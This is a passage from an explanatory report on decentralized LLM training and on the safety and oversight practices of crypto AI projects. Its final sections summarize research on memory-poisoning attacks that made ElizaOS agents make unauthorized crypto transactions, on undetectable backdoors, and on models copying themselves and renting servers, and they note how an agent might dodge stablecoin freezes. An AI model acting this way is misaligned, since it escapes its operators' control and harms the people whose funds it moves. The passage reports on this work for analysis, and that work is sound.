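Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In the version called top-*k*, each machine sends only its *k* largest changes and their positions, and the other machines treat the rest as zero. This reduces the data sent much more than rounding does, but a parameter that needs a small change in every round might never get one.

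Error feedback fixes that problem by having the machine save everything it left out or rounded off and add it to the next round's changes. Small changes in the same direction then build up until they are large enough to send.

Combining these methods with DiLoCo was difficult. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that simply adding top-*k* to DiLoCo made the model much worse. They also noticed that the record of leftovers behaves a lot like momentum, since both carry information from earlier rounds into later ones. Their method, SparseLoCo, replaces the shared momentum with each machine's leftovers.

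In each round, machine *r* calculates the difference dᵣ as before. It then works out what to send, sᵣ, and what to keep, eᵣ:

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + dᵣ))

eᵣ ← βeᵣ + dᵣ − sᵣ

Q is the rounding, and β is 0.95, so old leftovers slowly fade. Every machine then averages what all *R* machines sent and makes the same update:

θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

Suppose a model has four parameters and each machine sends only one number per round. In the first round, a machine's changes are 5, 3, 1 and −2. It sends the 5 and keeps 0, 3, 1 and −2. In the second round, its changes are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Adding 95% of the numbers it kept gives 3, 4.85, 0.95 and −2.9, so it sends the 4.85 for the second parameter, even though the first parameter had a larger change in both rounds.

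Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight machines that took 15 steps between exchanges. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

| Method | Final loss | Size of each update | Exchanges | Size × exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
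| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of the values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of the values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

With the 3.12% setting, SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of ordinary training while sending almost 900 times less data. It also did better than DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much. With the 0.78% setting, which leaves out more data, SparseLoCo did slightly worse than DiLoCo.

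### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they used SparseLoCo on a model with 72 billion parameters. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096. Without compression, one block takes

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

From each block, a machine sends only the 64 largest values, or 1.56% of them. It rounds each value to 2 bits, which allows four levels. It also has to say which of the 4,096 positions the value belongs to, and this takes 12 bits because 2¹² = 4,096. The compressed block therefore takes

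64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

and 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146, so the update is about 146 times smaller.

Most of the remaining data consists of positions. A more compact code could in theory describe them in about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the compression to nearly 220 times, but the team found that such codes took too long to compute. The figure of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers, and the compression is about 37 times relative to the 8-bit numbers that some earlier runs used.

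The machines also took 30 training steps between exchanges. Together, the two measures cut the data sent per step by a factor of about 4,400.

### How Gauntlet scores strangers

Participants can send junk to collect the reward, and compression doesn't prevent this. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, Psyche's 40-billion-parameter model, avoided the problem by accepting only approved contributors. Templar, Covenant's subnet, let anyone join and relied on its scoring system, Gauntlet, to guard against junk.

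Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain the main test. A validator measures the model's loss on some text, *D*, applies one participant's update on a small scale, and measures the loss again:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − γdₚ, D)

Here dₚ is the participant's update and γ is a small number. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A useless update scores about zero, and a harmful one scores below zero.

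These scores vary a lot from round to round, and a validator has time to test only a few participants in each. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the participants tested in that round. It then combines the rankings over time with a rating system, as chess and online games do with match results.

A participant could still copy someone else's good update. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text to train on, and the validator checks whether the update helps more with that text than with randomly chosen text. An update trained on the assigned text usually does, but a copied one should do so only about half the time, so its average result on this check is close to zero. Gauntlet multiplies the participant's rating by this average, which brings a copier's rating close to zero as well.

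Quick checks also flag updates that arrive late, have the wrong format or come from an outdated copy of the model. Covenant rescaled every update to a typical size to stop anyone from dominating the average with a very large one.

Gauntlet first ran on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In that version, pay rose with the square of how far a participant's score was above the lowest score, so a participant twice as far above it earned four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this formula because they wanted someone with ten chips to run one strong participant instead of ten weak ones.

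Checking whether an update lowers the model's loss is a much better test of work than most Bittensor subnets have, because training is meant to lower loss, and anyone with the update and the text can repeat the calculation. But Gauntlet's designers admit that a participant could send a damaging update before its rating falls, or misbehave in a way the tests miss. An update could also lower the loss while teaching the model something harmful, since loss measures only how well the model predicts text.

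### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion text tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word and are unrelated to crypto tokens. About 24 participants submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet accepted updates from 16.9 of them on average and 20 at most. At least 70 participants contributed at some point.

The figure of 70 is a count of blockchain accounts. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because an account can change hands. But one person can also own several accounts, so the number of independent people could be lower than 70.

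The table compares the model with two earlier ones trained over the internet and two trained in data centers. The scores come from the Covenant-72B report. The computation figures are estimates from a standard rule, 6 × parameters × training tokens. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short passage. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

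| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Text tokens | Operations | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
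| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the two earlier internet-trained models. It scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and one of six other tests, and lower on the remaining five, mostly by small margins. It used a little over half as much computation as LLaMA-2-70B, which suggests that slow connections and untrusted participants did little to reduce its quality.

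Better data accounts for part of Covenant-72B's performance. The model scored 62.5 on MMLU, below LLaMA-2-70B, before a short final training phase on selected material, including math, code and examples of following instructions. That phase used just over 1% of the training text and raised the score by 4.6 points. Developers in 2026 also knew much more about choosing training text than Meta did in 2023, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of training over the internet from that of better data.

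After further training as a chatbot, the model scored 64.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 40.7% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. It also did better on math problems, but it did worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 55.0% to LLaMA's 63.2%.

In *ImportAI 449*, Clark called the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training, and noted that the model it matched, LLaMA-2-70B, dated from 2023. LLaMA-2-70B wasn't the best model even then, as OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. By Kryś and colleagues' standard of marginal risk, a model at this level adds little danger, because people could already download much stronger ones, such as DeepSeek-R1.

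### Data-center chips, not home computers

Several accounts of Covenant-72B give the impression that people trained it on ordinary home computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections", and the crypto news site Unchained wrote that the contributors used "commodity hardware".

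Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are built for data centers. With 20 participants, at least 160 of these chips would have been working at once. The report uses the word "commodity" to describe the internet links, not the hardware.

Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting eight B200 chips costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that almost nobody can afford to join. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which develops a competing training system on another Bittensor subnet, but the conclusion seems fair. The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months of running time. A participant who rented the chips throughout would have spent more than $100,000, which the rewards might or might not have covered.

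The connections were probably better than home connections too. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes. The report lists limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, and an average exchange time of 70 seconds. But at those speeds, the upload alone would take 145 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The figures nearly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, or if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. In either case, the connections would have been about eight times faster than the stated limits.

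With 70-second exchanges, the chips spent 94.5% of their time training. If the exchanges had taken 12 minutes, the share would have been about 62%. SparseLoCo would still have worked, but the participants would have paid for a lot of idle chip time.

### Which parts stayed central

"Decentralized" can refer to who may take part, whose machines do the work, who makes the rules and who owns the result. Covenant-72B was decentralized in some of these respects but much less so in others.

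People could join the run without permission, which is its clearest advance over INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, but the price of the chips limited how many could do so.

The hardware had many owners, but participants uploaded their updates to storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and downloaded each other's updates from there. They therefore didn't have to connect to each other directly, and every update had a reliable timestamp. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced this arrangement that it made training depend on the cloud provider. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped until the participants found a replacement.

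Covenant made most of the rules. Its staff chose the model's design and the training text. They also changed the plan during the run, for example by extending the schedule when fewer participants turned up than expected and making the updates smaller when progress stalled. Fine-tuning, which turned the model into a chatbot, happened separately after the joint training ended.

Under the 2025 version of Gauntlet, several validators could influence a participant's pay through Yuma Consensus, but the validator with the most stake chose whose updates went into the model. It also supplied the copies of the model that newcomers started from. The designers called this a simplification that they could remove later.

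Ownership was the most open part of Covenant's project. Covenant published the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell it, so nobody can withdraw it. Contributors received tokens but no special rights over the model, whereas Pluralis's design would give contributors part ownership.

### The INTELLECT and Psyche runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, and the machines exchanged updates as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips across 14 machines. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than 8 minutes exchanging updates, so they spent 82% of the time training.

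Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of computation. Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have wasted much computation, though the total amount used was small.

Consilience was four times as large as INTELLECT-1 and used about five times as much computation, but it scored lower on all seven tests in the Covenant-72B report. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing. The tested version was a saved copy from Psyche's first run, and the project was still going, so this may not be its final score. Still, the result is a reason not to judge these projects by the size of their models.

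Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-2, over the internet using reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating attempts suits a slow network because machines can work independently and can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts took four times as much computation as the training itself. However, INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so much of its ability came from the company that had trained QwQ-32B.

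INTELLECT-3 was a larger project of the same type, but Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized setting. Its performance is therefore evidence of the company's skill at reinforcement learning, not of what strangers can train together over the internet. Epoch AI takes the run's success as a sign that larger decentralized projects could follow. The choice of a centralized setting is also a sign that a company with the tools to train over the internet may prefer a data center.

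Prime Intellect found enough approved contributors to train INTELLECT-1 without a token. Covenant paid unvetted contributors in tokens and attracted more computing power. Tokens may therefore help recruit strangers, but the methods that made training over slow connections possible work just as well without them.

### Larger models since March 2026

Several projects have since announced models larger than Covenant-72B, measured by number of parameters. How much a model learns also depends on how much text it is trained on.

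In mid-2026, Macrocosmos began training Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. It divided the model into 16 consecutive pieces, so each machine needed only one A100 chip, at about $1.25 an hour, whereas Covenant's participants each had to hold the whole model. Machines that hold different pieces have to pass results to each other constantly during training. Macrocosmos compressed these results by a factor of 64, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, and reached about 65% of the speed of chips in a single data center.

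Orion-100B trained for about two days on 1.1 billion text tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to match Covenant-72B's total. It ran on 48 chips in five American data centers, and outsiders couldn't join. Cruz presents it as a test of the technology, and it is promising as a test. Macrocosmos's earlier attempt, a 15-billion-parameter run that anyone could join, collapsed almost immediately in June 2025 under heavy load and attacks from participants.

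Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, demonstrated training on an even larger model, with 176 billion parameters, across four machines connected by the internet. Victor called this a proof point in *Bittensor This Week*. Four machines are enough to test the software, but far too few to train a model of that size in a reasonable time. The crypto company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a system from June 2025 for training models with 107 billion parameters. 0G's own comparison describes DiLoCoX as a framework, whereas Covenant produced a working model that people can download.

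Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves made the most ambitious promise, which was to train a trillion-parameter model. He relaunched Covenant's old subnet under the name Teutonic within days of the company's exit, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him as saying, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." According to BlockEden.xyz, the run was due to start in the second half of May 2026.

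The subnet's next finished model had 8.6 billion parameters. It came from a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, described in the model's documentation, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each miner took the best model so far, the "king", and tried to improve it. A challenger became king if it predicted a set of test passages better than the king by a clear margin. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels.

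Teutonic-I is about an eighth of the size of Covenant-72B but scored higher on 10 of 11 tests, including MMLU (75.3 against 67.1). This is a real improvement in what a Bittensor subnet has produced. Miners could use any training method and data, so the contest rewarded good ideas as well as computing power. The documentation doesn't name the contest's datasets or mention whether anyone checked them for test questions, so some of the gain may come from training on those questions.

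The contest also avoided the problem of slow connections between machines, which DiLoCo and SparseLoCo were designed to solve. Each miner trained a complete model on their own machines, and the network only chose between the results. But this means no single step can be larger than one miner can afford. That limit is fine for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, but with a trillion, every challenger would need a data center.

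Teutonic's next model is to have 110 billion parameters, with about 7 billion active for any one piece of text. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the model's documentation, says in a copy stored in August 2026 that the parameters were still random numbers.

### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. That is near the top of the range the estimate covered, so the model did not narrow the gap much.

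The gap was shrinking. Since 2020, the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, so it doesn't expect decentralized runs to catch up this decade.

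Growing 20 times a year is easier from a very small start than it is to sustain, but there seems to be technical room for further growth. Epoch AI calculates that better compression could have let INTELLECT-1's setup train a model eight times larger, which would justify about 64 times as much computation because larger models also need more text. It concludes that chip supply is a more serious limit than internet connections.

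Two earlier projects suggest how many chips volunteers and investors might provide. Folding@home, in which people donated computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 40 times as many as Covenant-72B and similar to GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a leading model in 2025.

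Training over the internet is harder to scale than Bitcoin mining, which advocates prefer as a comparison because tokens paid for Bitcoin's machines. Bitcoin miners can work almost entirely independently, so a machine's location doesn't affect its usefulness, while training loses more efficiency as machines are added. A contributor with a lot of good chips could also rent them to an AI company, so a network would have to pay competitive prices. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centers.

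If the leading companies kept up the earlier pace through 2026, their largest training runs would use about 5,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B by the end of the year. Even Marin, an academic project that began at Stanford University, has moved well ahead of Covenant-72B. It is training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, and publishes its code, data and results as it goes. Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the run would use 18 trillion text tokens and was due to finish its main phase on December 1.

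Marin's plan calls for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, between five and six times as many as Covenant-72B, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run uses 11 Nvidia systems with 72 processors each, and a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated computing power for it. Outsiders can inspect Marin's training more closely than that of most crypto projects, but the run depends on a donor, and strangers cannot add their own machines.

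## What safety work the projects carried out

Safety work on an AI system includes testing what harm it can do, training it to behave better, and giving someone the power to block or withdraw it. The models trained over the internet so far are weak enough that skipping this work does little damage, but their builders aim to train much larger ones. SingularityNET promised benevolent AI in 2019, so it has had the most time to show results.

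### SingularityNET's reputation scores

SingularityNET promised to reward "beneficial players", which requires a way to identify them. Its researchers developed a reputation system that might have helped. *Reputation System for Online Communities (in Russian)* (2018) says this work was under way within the project and links to a public code repository.

The system's aim was narrower than the promise. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, wanted above all to catch scammers who inflate their own reputations by trading worthless services. Their method, called weighted liquid rank, counts each rating according to how much the buyer paid and how good the buyer's own reputation is. In simplified form,

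seller's score = sum over buyers of (buyer's reputation × amount paid × rating)

Suppose an established buyer with a reputation of 0.8 pays 10 tokens and gives the top rating of 1. This adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the seller's score. If a scammer made the same purchase from each of 20 new accounts with a reputation of 0.01, this would add only 20 × 0.01 × 10 = 2. But the scammer could have each account pay 100 tokens, which would add 20. The money goes back to the scammer, so the only cost is the transaction fees.

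The researchers tested the system in simulations. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) looked for market conditions in which honest participants were safe from scams and got the ratings they deserved. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a system could also spread income more fairly. It gave an example in which the system did so and buyers also benefited because more businesses took part. Simulations are a sensible start, but the researchers decide how the simulated scammers behave.

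*Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation system for AI agents that buy online services. It cites a cost of $0.0027 to manipulate the median reputation in active agent marketplaces, which is 1/259 of the median volume of about 70 cents. The proposed system would rate a provider by tracing payments outward from the providers a buyer already uses. A thousand fake accounts that pay only each other would earn no reputation, because no money reaches them from anyone the buyer trusts. An honest newcomer would also have no reputation until someone the buyer trusts became a customer.

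Even a reputation system that nobody could cheat would measure only whether customers were satisfied. Like Bittensor's original ranking formula, its score would leave out the effects on everyone else, so it couldn't identify beneficial players.

As of 2024, no tool on the marketplace had to satisfy an ethics committee or come with proof of safety yet, according to SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a report by an elected council and its collaborators. The same was true of many projects that SingularityNET funded through its grant program, Deep Funding, which is separate from Buterin's voting method of the same name.

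An undated SingularityNET plan, *Reputation & Voting Weight System*, would also use reputation in grant votes, giving more say to people who had contributed to the community. Their scores could draw on past votes, work on proposals and token holdings. Each person would have one hidden identity, to stop anyone from voting through several accounts, and administrators would be able to see which accounts belonged together. This could make grant votes less dependent on wealth, but the plan only lists requirements and isn't evidence that anyone built the system. The system also has little to do with whether an AI service is safe.

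### What became of token-holder oversight

SingularityNET's 2019 whitepaper also set out a five-year schedule for giving token holders more power. Token holders would vote on minor changes in the first two years and on major changes from the third. By the fifth year, a major change would need a 65% majority.

Token holders did vote, including on the 2024 token merger, but the *Blueprint* reports that only the Foundation could call a vote and that it also set the rules. Token holders could accept or reject a finished proposal, but they couldn't amend it or submit their own. They had to vote on the merger before the Foundation released the new alliance's constitution.

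The Supervisory Council, the group behind the *Blueprint*, was another attempt at oversight. Fewer than 100 people voted in its election, and it served for seven months. Its mandate included suggesting ways to provide "ongoing ethical commentary and supervision", but its recommendations weren't binding. The Foundation also held the keys to the wallets of the council, Deep Funding and the volunteer Ambassador Program. It could stop many of these groups' payments immediately and cut off almost all of their funding within three months.

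The council concluded that SingularityNET was spending more and more on development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". The Foundation had started work on a risk management framework, but it had no practical influence yet. The Foundation had also launched a Global AI Ethics Initiative, which still needed funding and didn't seem to bind anyone. The council wrote that ethical decisions were made in private.

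The council members had publicly opposed the Foundation in a major vote, so they weren't neutral. But one of the report's four main authors worked for the Foundation, so the report is harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders. It describes the situation in 2024, and the Foundation may have done more since.

The council also proposed a good test of whether oversight is real, which is that checks and balances should stop at least one Foundation project for ethical or safety reasons. It recommended an independent body with the power to enforce its decisions, a safety officer involved in development, and a separate fund for safety research. A company could adopt these fairly ordinary arrangements without a token.

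### The grants for beneficial AGI

SingularityNET's later programs aim at "beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities that is good for humanity. In November 2024, SingularityNET invited developers to apply for more than $1 million in grants. The announcement, PR Newswire's *Democratising AI for good* (2024), presents the grants as a way to advance benevolent AGI, but asks for applications that "push the frontiers of AGI development".

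SingularityNET's $1 million in grants went to 16 projects, a little over $60,000 each on average. *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025) lists neuro-symbolic architectures and quantum computing among their topics. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, which could make an AI's reasoning easier to inspect. That would be useful for safety, but people work on these topics mainly to make AI more capable. Whether the grants count as safety work depends on what the projects found about risks or safeguards.

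SingularityNET's BGI Nexus program (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence") asked people more directly about benefits, by having them compare proposals two at a time and choose the better use of grant money. According to BGI Nexus, there were 25 eligible proposals, and each voter made eight comparisons. That is less than 3% of the 300 possible pairs, and the system combined the voters' answers into a ranking.

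This is a reasonable way to collect many people's opinions without asking anyone to read 25 proposals. But the voters were judging plans, and a proposal can describe a flourishing future well and still produce nothing. The program's effect on safety therefore depends on what the winners deliver.

### What the Covenant-72B report covers

In their technical report on Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues tested the chat version of the model on 13 benchmarks covering science, math, common sense, reasoning and following instructions. None of the benchmarks measures whether the model deceives people or helps them commit crimes.

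| Safety measure | In the main text of the Covenant-72B report |
|---|---|
| Tests for harmful use | None found |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | None found. The data for the chat version covered conversation, code, math, science and agent tasks. |
| Evaluation by outsiders | None found. The team ran standard benchmarks itself. |
| Release policy | Public release under the Apache License, including copies saved during training |
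| Party responsible after release | None found. The report gives an email address for correspondence. |

The chat model may still refuse some requests, since the public conversation datasets it was trained on could contain refusals. But without a test, neither Covenant nor its users know how often it does.

The missing tests would matter more for a stronger successor. Covenant's chat model did well at following instructions, and a model that improves at this will also follow harmful instructions better unless its developers train it to refuse them.

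Covenant's openness lets outside researchers run their own safety tests without asking permission. They can also compare the copies saved during training to see when an unwanted behavior appeared, which they can't do with a closed model. But if they find a serious problem, they can only publish a warning and a corrected version.

### Who decides what a model refuses

Some developers leave out refusals on purpose. Alexander Long of Pluralis, for instance, set out to build an "uncensored" rival to the big companies' models. The argument is that a refusal reflects somebody's judgment about which requests are legitimate. If a company in California makes that judgment for everyone, people elsewhere are subject to its views on politics, sex or drugs. Companies may also refuse harmless requests to avoid bad publicity.

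That is a good argument for letting different communities set different rules. Allen and colleagues describe how DAOs might let each community govern its own version of an openly available model. The argument is weaker for having no rules, because some rules protect people outside the community. A community's standards on profanity mostly affect its own members, but if it allows its model to help with cyberattacks, the victims will be people who had no vote. Not training a model to refuse requests is also a choice about values, and the Covenant-72B report doesn't describe a vote on that choice by the people who contributed computers.

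Allen and colleagues think public input would be useful for choosing the data used late in training, the scope of safety tests, and the results a model must achieve before release. A token network could put these decisions to its members, but the examples Allen and colleagues found hadn't done so. Modulus Labs and Giza, two crypto companies that work on proving AI results, have explored using DAOs, but only for the technical settings of their networks, not for the models.

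Much of the work on public control of model behavior has come from centralized companies. Google DeepMind tested whether language models could write statements that people with different views would all accept. OpenAI funded experiments in collective decision-making, one of which, Inclusive.AI, used DAO voting to involve groups that technology companies often overlook. These experiments ran into difficulties that token networks would also face, such as unrepresentative participants and opinions that changed often. The companies also had little incentive to give up control, and no major developer seems to have meaningfully adopted such a system.

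Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses in training, which sets out principles for how its models should behave. Publishing it doesn't guarantee that the models comply, but it lets outsiders compare the models' behavior with a stated standard. The main text of the Covenant-72B report contains no such standard.

### How to prove which model ran

The field's main technical contribution to safety is a set of methods for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised. A dishonest provider might substitute a smaller model to save money, or a version of the same model without its safeguards, and users would have trouble noticing because they see only the answer.

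Allen and colleagues express what the user wants to know as an equation:

Output = Program(Input)

Here the program is the advertised model, the input is the user's question and the output is the answer. There are several ways to check that the answer came from running that model on that question.

**Trusted hardware** runs the model inside a sealed area of a chip. The chip then signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the program. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. This method is already in commercial use, including at Chutes, the Bittensor subnet.

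The seal protects against software, but not against someone with physical access to the machine. To encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, current designs always turn the same data into the same scrambled pattern. In an attack called TEE.Fail, researchers exploited this by connecting equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory. This is a serious weakness for a network that anyone can join, because the stranger who runs the model may have the computer at home. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, which could help a spy agency produce valid certificates for a fake machine.

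The provider produces a **cryptographic proof** that the output came from a particular model. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the model's parameters or trusting the hardware. But creating it is slow. In tests by Modulus Labs, it took about a minute on a powerful server for a network with 18 million parameters. Covenant-72B has about 4,000 times as many, and a language model runs once for every token of its answer.

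Newer systems are faster, but they usually replace the model's numbers with rounded ones that suit the mathematics. The proof then applies to the rounded model, whose answers can differ from the original's.

**Repeated computation.** The provider posts an answer along with a deposit. Other participants have a limited time to repeat the work and object. If one of them does, a smart contract decides who is right without running the whole model. Both sides submit a fingerprint of their calculation at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, which it can check itself. Whoever is wrong loses the deposit. A dispute over a calculation with a trillion steps takes only about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

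Two computers can also run the same model correctly and get different answers. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. AI chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their answers differ slightly. A system called Verde makes every machine add in the same order. Another system, TAO (unrelated to Bittensor's token), accepts differences within a range that its designers measured for each type of operation.

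In a **statistical spot check**, the provider commits to a record of all the model's internal activity, and the user checks a randomly chosen path through it. This adds only milliseconds and works well against a provider that has secretly swapped in another model, but it doesn't yet fully protect against one that fabricates the record.

| Method | Extra cost | What the user has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
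| Trusted hardware | Under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, close to zero for 70 billion | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | About a minute for 18 million parameters | The cryptography |
| Repeated computation | One more full run for each participant who checks | At least one honest participant who checks in time |
| Statistical spot checks | Milliseconds | The provider not forging the whole record |

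Trusted hardware is the only one of these that looks ready to protect large models against a range of software attacks. It doesn't need a token, and ordinary cloud companies are adopting it too. Microsoft's Azure offers a preview version, and Anthropic has published a design. Crypto still deserves part of the credit, because demand from blockchain projects has helped develop some of these techniques, especially cryptographic proofs.

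### What a valid certificate leaves out

Allen and colleagues illustrate the need for these methods with a user who tells a chatbot that their shadow is the wrong color. The chatbot replies that the user has "Umbrachromotosis", which can be fatal within days, and offers a cure for 0.24 ETH, Ethereum's currency. The user could use a certificate to check whether a hacker had tampered with the system.

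Now suppose the model learned this behavior in training, with no hacker involved. The advertised model received the question and produced the scam, so the equation holds and the certificate is valid. Verification protects the model from outside interference, but it doesn't correct the model's own behavior.

Recording the training data on a blockchain doesn't solve this problem either. Even an accurate record isn't enough to predict how the model will behave, because its behavior also depends on the training procedure. Repeating the training to check the record would probably produce a slightly different model, since large training runs involve a lot of randomness. Even someone with all the parameters has no generally reliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a certain trigger.

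Lui and colleagues similarly conclude that decentralized networks in general give attackers more ways in, because some participants protect their computers badly. A permanent record helps investigators after an attack, but can't by itself stop someone from poisoning a model with bad data.

Verification becomes valuable for safety once someone has tested the model. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a model and finds it safe enough for hospitals. That result is much less useful if a hospital's supplier can secretly run another version. A certificate can show that the hospital is using the model the laboratory tested. But the certificate is only as reassuring as the laboratory's tests, and the main text of the Covenant-72B report describes no safety tests that a certificate could refer to.

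Allen and colleagues also describe a way to audit a secret program. A language model inside trusted hardware reads the program's code, looks for known weaknesses and backdoors, and publishes a score tied to the code's fingerprint. Users would learn something about the program's quality without seeing the code. But a programmer might write code that fools the model, which the researchers list as an open problem.

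### Agents with their own wallets

Verification matters most when an AI agent can spend money without anyone's approval. RockyBot, a trading bot from Modulus Labs, is an early example of such an agent. Its cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model made the trading decisions, so the operator can't secretly interfere, but they wouldn't prevent the model from making a bad trade.

In experiments, Patlan and colleagues attacked the memory of agents built with ElizaOS, a framework whose agents manage significant amounts of cryptocurrency. These agents store notes from earlier conversations and consult them before acting. By making small changes to these notes, the researchers got agents to carry out transactions that their owners hadn't authorized. The attack changes only what the underlying model reads, so the model itself can be working exactly as before.

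Trusted hardware would stop a corrupt computer from altering the notes, but it wouldn't help if the agent copied a false note from a social media post. A bank might be able to reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas blockchain payments are normally final. The agent's operator could switch it off to prevent further losses, but would have no simple way to get the money back.

The operator's off-switch works even when an agent has a wallet. The wallet lets the agent pay without human approval, but the agent still runs on a server, and whoever controls the server can turn it off. Allen and colleagues distinguish between an agent that makes its own decisions and one that nobody can shut down.

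An agent would be much harder to stop if it could rent new servers and copy itself onto them. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues tested whether models could spread to outside computers. The models managed many of the separate steps, such as renting cloud servers and writing programs that spread, but failed at the whole task, partly because providers asked for proof of identity. Newer models may do better, and a decentralized market that rents out computers without identity checks would remove one of the obstacles the tested models faced.

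An agent's money might give someone a way to intervene. Most agents pay in stablecoins. Circle and Tether issue the main ones and can freeze them, as they have done to enforce sanctions. An agent that relied on them could lose access to its funds while renting a server. This useful safeguard exists because these stablecoins are centralized. A capable agent could avoid it by switching to a currency without an issuer, though it would then face volatile prices.

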